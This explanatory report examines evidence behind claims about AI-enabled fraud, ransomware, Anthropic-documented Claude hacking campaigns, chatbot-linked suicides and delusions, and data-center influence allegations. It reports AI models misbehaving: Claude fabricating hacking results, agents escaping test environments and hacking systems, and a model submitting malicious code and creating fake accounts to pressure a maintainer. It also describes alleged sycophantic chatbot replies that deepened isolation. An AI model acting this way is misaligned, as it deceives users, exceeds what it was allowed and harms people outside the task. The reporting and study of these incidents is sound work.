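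Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, said that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, and that the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube. Police did not name the company, but Arup came forward in May and confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The evidence that AI was used comes from a police investigation and the company's confirmation, whereas a complaint to the FBI may rest only on the victim's impression.

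Police believe that the fraudsters recorded the video in advance and that there was no real interaction, although many retellings suggest that the employee talked with live deepfakes. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the conference and sent further payment orders by instant message, according to China Daily (2024). Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the criminals did not compromise any systems, and suggests calling the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

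The fraud might have succeeded even without the video. Email fraud against businesses cost American victims $2.9 billion in 2023, and much of the Arup scheme used the same methods. But seeing what looked like senior colleagues could easily have settled an employee's doubts about such large payments. Police had made no arrests when they first described the case.

Cases like Arup's are rare but can be very expensive. Hong Kong police handled 13,097 reports of online fraud in the first five months of 2024, with losses of HK$2.2 billion, according to Lo (2024) in the South China Morning Post. Arup's loss was about 9% of that amount. The Hong Kong government said police received only three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November. Arup also lost nearly as much as the $30.3 million reported in all 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise that the FBI received in 2025.

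### Where "$40 billion" comes from

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI "could enable" American fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, compared with $12.3 billion in 2023. Its staff gave each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's data a score for "generative AI fraud risk", then assumed growth rates for them under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The forecast therefore depends heavily on their judgement, and Deloitte did not count any AI scams to produce it.

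Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion closely matches the total losses for all 26 crime types in the FBI's 2023 report, $12.35 billion. That total includes internet crimes such as ransomware and undelivered goods, whether or not AI played a part, so the starting figure doesn't measure AI fraud either.

At Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year, losses would have reached about $21.4 billion in 2025. So far, the forecast has been close to the FBI's total for all internet crime, which was $20.9 billion that year, but it would be 24 times the FBI's count if read as a prediction of AI fraud alone.

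Deloitte's wording made the two easy to confuse. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, reported a base case in which "fraud from generative AI" would rise from $12.3 billion to $30 billion. The better-known $40 billion therefore appears to come from the aggressive scenario. Quartz described the $40 billion as American banking losses. ScamVerify, which sells scam detection, gives $40 billion as the worldwide total for AI-enabled fraud in 2027 and credits Juniper Research and Experian. It puts the worldwide total for 2025 at $12.5 billion, which is also the FBI's figure for all internet crime reported to it in 2023.

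## AI and cyberattacks: a withdrawn statistic and confirmed intrusions

The Arup employee could describe the fake video call to the police, but a hacked company usually finds missing data and some traces on its computers, which rarely show whether the intruder used AI. Anyone counting AI-assisted attacks therefore has to infer the use of AI from other evidence. One widely repeated statistic from 2025 was based on the names of the criminal groups.

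### Where 80.83% came from

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Their exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, which they dated to 2023 and 2024.

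Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all of their attacks, without giving evidence that AI played a part in any particular attack. LockBit accounted for 815 attacks, RansomHub for 548 and Akira for 314, and the totals for all eight groups add up to exactly 2,272. If one member of a group had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all of that group's attacks could have counted as AI-driven.

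The labels have little support. For four groups that carried out three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the source cited for each is a general overview from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For Akira, it is a web article whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", although the attacks in the count happened earlier. FunkSec has the most relevant source, a report by the security firm Check Point whose title includes both "powered by AI" and "alleged". But FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks, about 3%.

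The total of 2,811 is also the sum of the 2024 column in the paper's table of attacks by the "top 10 AI associated" ransomware groups, so it covers ten groups in one year, not all ransomware attacks recorded over two years. The 539 attacks that make up the other 19% belong to Play and Medusa, which the table also treats as AI-associated. By the table's labels, the share would have been 100%. Neither percentage describes ransomware in general, because the total leaves out every group without the label.

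### Objections and withdrawal

MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Trade publications repeated the figure. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical" and came from real-world data.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group uses AI, and that the claim was untrue of the many groups he monitors. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the authors had never explained how they decided a group was using AI. He had tracked many of the groups for his job and said they did not use it.

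Anyone who reads the paper can confirm that the evidence is missing. It is harder to check whether the groups avoided AI, since even an expert who follows a group closely might not notice that a chatbot had written one of its emails. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, criminals were already selling ransomware they had made with AI. Beaumont's claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", from a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, was therefore too strong.

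Both critics also mocked the paper's examples. Siegel and colleagues cited WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered" attacks, though both date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Hutchins pointed out that several of the groups in the paper had disbanded before 2023. This criticism of the examples is fair, but it does not affect the count, because the eight groups counted were all active in 2024.

Safe Security also had a commercial interest in the paper. It funded the collaboration, and two MIT professors sat on its board, according to Techzine. The paper's title page discloses that two authors worked for the company, but does not mention the funding or the board seats. Among other things, the paper recommends that companies use AI to assess their cyber risks, and cites a Safe Security blog post in support. None of this shows that the figure is wrong, but it gives readers a reason to check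 the method before they repeat the result. Few of the people who repeated it seem to have done so.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point implies that the 80.83% figure was not a measurement. The school also rewrote its blog post. Church's new version, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, discusses AI attacks in general terms and leaves out the number. No revised paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI.

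### Two campaigns that Anthropic found

An AI company can see what its customers ask its models to do, which gives it a kind of evidence that the MIT paper lacked. In 2025 Anthropic published accounts of two hacking campaigns that used Claude Code, a version of its Claude model that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer.

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Claude helped the criminal find organisations with weak defences, break into them and sort through the stolen files. It also worked out how much each victim could afford and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic wrote that the campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious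 institutions. It did not say whether any of them paid. The ransom notes printed in the report were simulations.

The second account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese government. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a "handful" of them. Some coverage treated all the targets as breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

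Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking to breaking in, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take. The company inferred this split from its own records, in which requests arrived faster than a person could have typed them. The percentage depends on what counts as a piece of work, since a program that tries a thousand passwords does a lot of work but may achieve little. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims.

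Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop a more useful estimate, that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. He also said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A government that wanted the information could presumably have found ten hackers. So Claude may have made the espionage cheaper, or let the same staff attack more targets at once, without being the reason it took place.

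### What outsiders could check

The November report drew heavy criticism because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces specific to an attacker, such as the addresses of the computers an attack came from or the tools it used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. Without them, a company could not tell whether it too had been a victim. Beaumont wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence".

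Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. The August report also mentions sharing indicators with "key partners". This partly answers the complaint, because the partners could look for the attackers and warn others, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

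Publishing the indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, either. Indicators can help a victim establish that a certain group broke in, but the evidence for AI's share of the work is in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were.

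The evidence for Chinese sponsorship varies in quality. Klein cited a list of targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security, and overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. The holiday is stronger evidence that they were in China than the office hours are, since several countries share Beijing's time zone, but neither shows who gave the orders. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

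Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model, where someone was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is speculation, and the spies may simply have taken a shortcut.

Outsiders can sometimes detect AI use without an AI company's logs. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators. Volexity was studying another group that it believed had links to China, and concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions that a person would have been unlikely to make, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

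Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), answered more of the criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases, including a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers also took a database of more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In July, Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware, so a second company with different data had seen part of what Anthropic saw. The evidence for Claude's role in the operation still comes only from Anthropic.

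Other cases in the report involve much less powerful attackers. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions. Anthropic says the way of working it described in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The cases are good evidence that such attacks happen, but Anthropic says it chose them because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

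### The rise in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

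This fits what Anthropic found over the preceding months. Its September report describes a trade in stolen access to AI models, and free software that lets anyone run attacks roughly as the Chinese group had. But it includes some exceptions to "not novel". In one, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic says the group confirmed the flaws in its own test lab, which is not the same as using them against a victim.

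Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than seven reports a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a report of a break-in does not show what tools the intruder used.

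The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of attacks. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals broke into a single software provider and through it took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. If each customer had to notify a regulator, that one intrusion would produce about 200 reports, as many as Japan had been getting in a month. A newly discovered flaw in a popular program could have a similar effect, with or without AI. There is no evidence that either of these happened in Japan in October, but a count of reports cannot rule them out.

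On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). "Targeting" includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, as it did for the 30 organisations in the Chinese case.

The British, Japanese and American reports together make it very likely that attacks increased in the autumn. AI probably contributed, because the NCSC identified the kinds of tools attackers were using and because people tend to do more of something when it gets easier. It is unknown how much of the increase would have happened without AI. To find out, investigators would need to examine a representative set of intrusions for signs of AI, as Volexity did for one group, and compare the results with those from an earlier period, which the MIT paper did not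 do.

### Admissions by AI companies

People generally find a statement more credible when it hurts the person who makes it, and courts in many countries apply a version of this idea, on the reasoning that few people invent facts that could cost them money or get them into trouble. Anthropic's accounts of hackers misusing Claude only partly meet this test. They embarrass the company by showing that its safeguards failed, but they also advertise how capable Claude is. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic also argued that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is something it sells.

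The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest of his own. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motive and does not show that any detail of the report was false.

A company's disclosure that its own AI caused trouble is more clearly against its interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The companies had little to gain from making these incidents up. No criminal directed the agents, so the incidents are malfunctions rather than misuse and do not belong in a count of attacks by hackers. The disclosures contributed to a regulatory problem in Europe, where the European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies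 as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarised.

OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut off live internet access during the training of such models. The pause supports OpenAI's account, because a company is unlikely to stop its most important work for 11 days over an invented incident.

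In another incident, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives the institute's account, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own published assessment. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, so the model had not escaped, and the account is awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic.

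An organisation's admission is good evidence only for the parts that damage it. The institute also says that no harm resulted, which an organisation in its position would want to be true, so that claim needs support from somebody else, such as the project's maintainer. Companies may also disclose an incident because the owners of the affected systems would have revealed it anyway, and they can still choose which details to include. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that EU law may not hold the companies responsible for such tests, because it exempts research.

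## Deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, nobody disputes the deaths. In the best-known case, both sides have the transcripts but disagree about whether the conversations caused the death. After a hack, by contrast, investigators often cannot tell whether the intruder used AI at all.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork the previous September and later wrote to it about his distress. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. The lawsuit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

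The parents allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood Adam, isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that the company never stopped the conversations. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* adds that OpenAI had loosened its rules twice. The company allegedly replaced refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going in May 2024, and removed the subject from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

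OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he said in his chats that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company attributed the death partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*. Nobody accuses Adam of misuse in the other sense of using AI to harm or deceive others.

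The parents' count and OpenAI's count can both be correct. A message that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include many warnings. But 100 referrals to help would be a small part of a record that grew by hundreds of messages a day, and they do not show that the other messages were safe. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and counted 74 warnings, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The Post may have used a narrower definition than OpenAI.

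OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, which left the court to decide what to make public. The full transcripts are much better evidence than either side's count, because a reader can see what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT replied and what he did next.

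The timing fits the parents' account, but a teenager whose depression was getting worse might also have written more and more, whatever the rules were. One person's history isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI might be able to do so by comparing many users' conversations from before and after February 2025, since it has the data.

### Where the lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled that a chatbot caused a death. The Raine case is one of 33 lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge is handling together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that there were 13 when a court first coordinated them at the end of January. Courts coordinate cases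 to avoid deciding the same questions repeatedly, whatever the merits of the claims. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father said that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

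Other cases involve delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid beliefs and helped direct them at her, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Daily Journal reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a related case while the state lawsuits continue. The ruling decided only where and when the claims can proceed.

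The best-known case against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, which she attributed to his long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, as described in *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. The ruling therefore did not determine why Sewell died, and the case settled before a court could. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

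Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney was to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but neither a bankruptcy nor a settlement is a court finding against the company.

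States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight others followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They might be able to prove this without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

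OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

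The figures describe what people typed and are not diagnoses. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Small error rates matter more when real cases are rare, a problem that also affects the count of Grok's images of children and bot detection. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of users, or about five-sevenths of the figure for psychosis and mania. The system would also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

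Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people turn to chatbots because they already feel unwell. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study in which as many as one in five American teenagers and young adults used chatbots or similar tools for mental health. To say anything about cause, OpenAI would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar non-users, or follow the same users over time, and it published neither comparison. The estimate is better evidence of how much ChatGPT's replies matter, since more than a million people a week may be writing to it about suicide.

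### How many deaths coincidence would produce

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The World Health Organization estimates the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or more than 200 a day, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The real number could be quite different, because suicide rates vary by age and country and the users are not a random sample of the world's population, but it would very probably still be in the tens of thousands.

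Some of those people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If one in ten did, there would be about 8,100 distressing transcripts a year, even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of the deaths. So when the only known link between a death and ChatGPT is that the person used it, the link is most likely a coincidence.

Chatbots could still be causing harm. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, about 4,000 more people would die each year, in addition to the 81,000 who would have died anyway. Nobody could detect that increase, or an equal decrease, by reading the news. ChatGPT might also talk some people out of suicide and encourage others, in which case the overall rate would hide much of the harm.

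The details of a case can make coincidence less likely. The Raines' claim rests on what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam over several months, which the arithmetic above does not address. But even a complete transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. After Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide, her mother, Laura Reiley, obtained nearly 1,800 pages of Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT. Reiley told WKBW that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not confided in ChatGPT.

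### Patients and their histories

Press reports often use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It is not an established diagnosis, and a literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) does propose a plausible mechanism, in which existing vulnerabilities combine with chatbot features such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users.

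A patient's earlier history affects how much of an illness a chatbot could explain. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot may have made it worse without starting it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot use cannot explain how his illness began, although it could help explain why he improved so little.

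*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who, by contrast, was exchanging messages with a chatbot before her symptoms began. Her parents found thousands of messages, starting three months before she came to hospital, in which the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her symptoms had started only a week before she came to hospital. This order fits the idea that the chatbot contributed, but she also had a fever and a racing heart, so doctors had to investigate physical causes.

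Larger collections of cases rely on reports from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone they know. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 first-hand and second-hand reports and rates delusions as present in 102 of them (55%). This percentage does not measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers only 19 people, but its researchers read the actual conversations instead of relying on anyone's memory. They recruited participants through a survey, a support organisation and journalists, so these are probably among the more severe cases.

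*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, used clinical notes rather than volunteers. Researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI and kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They separated chatbot use that worsened psychosis from harmless use, such as looking up recipes, and from delusions about AI, such as believing that an AI controlled one's thoughts, in patients with no record of using a chatbot. Every patient in the study had psychosis, so the study cannot show whether chatbot users are more likely to develop psychosis. Clinicians may also have failed to ask about chatbots or to write down the answer.

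*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports experimental evidence that a chatbot can also help. The trial studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half got four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, while the others waited. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group. However, the waiting group got no attention, which made it easier for Therabot to show a benefit, and staff supervised Therabot's conversations. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a general-purpose chatbot affects a distressed teenager who uses it alone.

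### Tests of the replies

Researchers cannot ethically give vulnerable people a chatbot they expect to be harmful, but they can test what it writes. A RAND Corporation study, published on the day the Raines sued, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide. It found that all three needed "further refinement", according to Fortune (2025).

Long conversations are harder to test than single questions. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and a user build up a false belief together. The researchers made 677 conversation histories from these transcripts, had newer models reply to them, and checked the replies for behaviours associated with the spirals. The newer models still showed such behaviours. Every model received the same histories, so differences between the replies came from the models, not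 the users. The experiment cannot show how the replies would have affected a person.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's main model and had clinicians compare its answers with those of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. They found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the comparison, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The percentages also measure the models' answers, not what happened to users. There would be much stronger evidence that the earlier design had done harm if suicide attempts fell after the update among ChatGPT users but not among similar people who did not use it.

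### Proof in court and proof in a population

An American civil court decides whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not helped cause the harm. In California the conduct usually has to be a "substantial factor", meaning more than a trivial one, but need not be the only cause. A jury could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about Adam's earlier difficulties and still find that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Epidemiologists study whether something changes a group's death rate. Unlike a jury, they can put off a conclusion, and they usually want several studies with good comparison groups before they call something a cause.

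The two approaches can reach different answers. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it would account for about 4,000 of 85,000 deaths a year. An epidemiologist would consider that a serious problem, but a family could not win a lawsuit with that statistic alone, because the chatbot would probably not have caused a death picked at random. The rate would have to more than double for the statistic alone to make the chatbot the more likely cause, a threshold some American courts have used in cases about drugs and chemicals. But a jury could conclude from a transcript that ChatGPT contributed to one death even if chatbots lowered the suicide rate overall.

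The lawsuits may also depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those rules do not apply. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If the San Francisco judge agrees with OpenAI, the families could lose their product liability claims without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT caused their relatives' deaths.

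## The claim that Chinese bots turned Americans against data centers

In 2026, people disagreed about why tens of millions of Americans oppose data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and noise. Investors and officials began to say that China was behind the opposition.

People making this claim often mixed two allegations: that China was paying American activists, and that Chinese accounts were posing as Americans online. Evidence of fake accounts came out in June and August, but it doesn't show that anyone paid an activist.

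### Allegations of foreign money

In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition to data centers was "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on the podcast *All-In* that it was starting to seem as though the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported both remarks in June and found that the theory was spreading among wealthy investors despite a lack of evidence.

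The most detailed case came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026, blames foreign state media, the charitable foundations of European billionaires, and a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai.

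The evidence about state media is solid, but these outlets publish under their own names. In March, *China Daily* ran an article headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". The institute found this suspicious because China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. This is a double standard, but a fairly common one for state media. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* pointed out that American and other international outlets had published many stories on the same subjects.

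Singham reportedly gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The institute also cites a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, which found that his groups worked together and took positions close to the Chinese government's. This shows that a rich man who sympathises with China funds groups that agree with him, but not that the Chinese government supplied the money or ordered a campaign against data centers. In a related Indian case, police in Delhi have alleged that the Chinese government is the network's "ultimate paymaster". Several groups named in the institute's report denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

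Much of the other money came from Europe, not China. The institute cites a count of more than $39 million in foreign donations to 12 organisations that oppose data centers, mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. It also considered it significant that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium came 107 days after more than 230 organisations had signed a letter asking for one. The organisations probably coordinated, as lobbyists usually do, but they signed the letter in their own names.

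Industry groups had also been collecting social media posts, but they admitted to Axios that they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies (*China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, 2026). Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. One post described failing water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia, a problem American newspapers had already reported.

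### The accusation in Utah

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the TV show *Shark Tank*, was backing Stratos, a data center planned for 40,000 acres in Utah. According to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026), he said on Fox Business on 11 May that his data scientists had discovered "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates.

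O'Leary said his team had looked into IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An IP address can suggest where somebody went online, but not who pays them. The nonprofit's communications director recalled him saying the CCP had funnelled millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. Those documents predate the fight over Stratos, so they could not show a payment made in 2026, but O'Leary never produced evidence of one.

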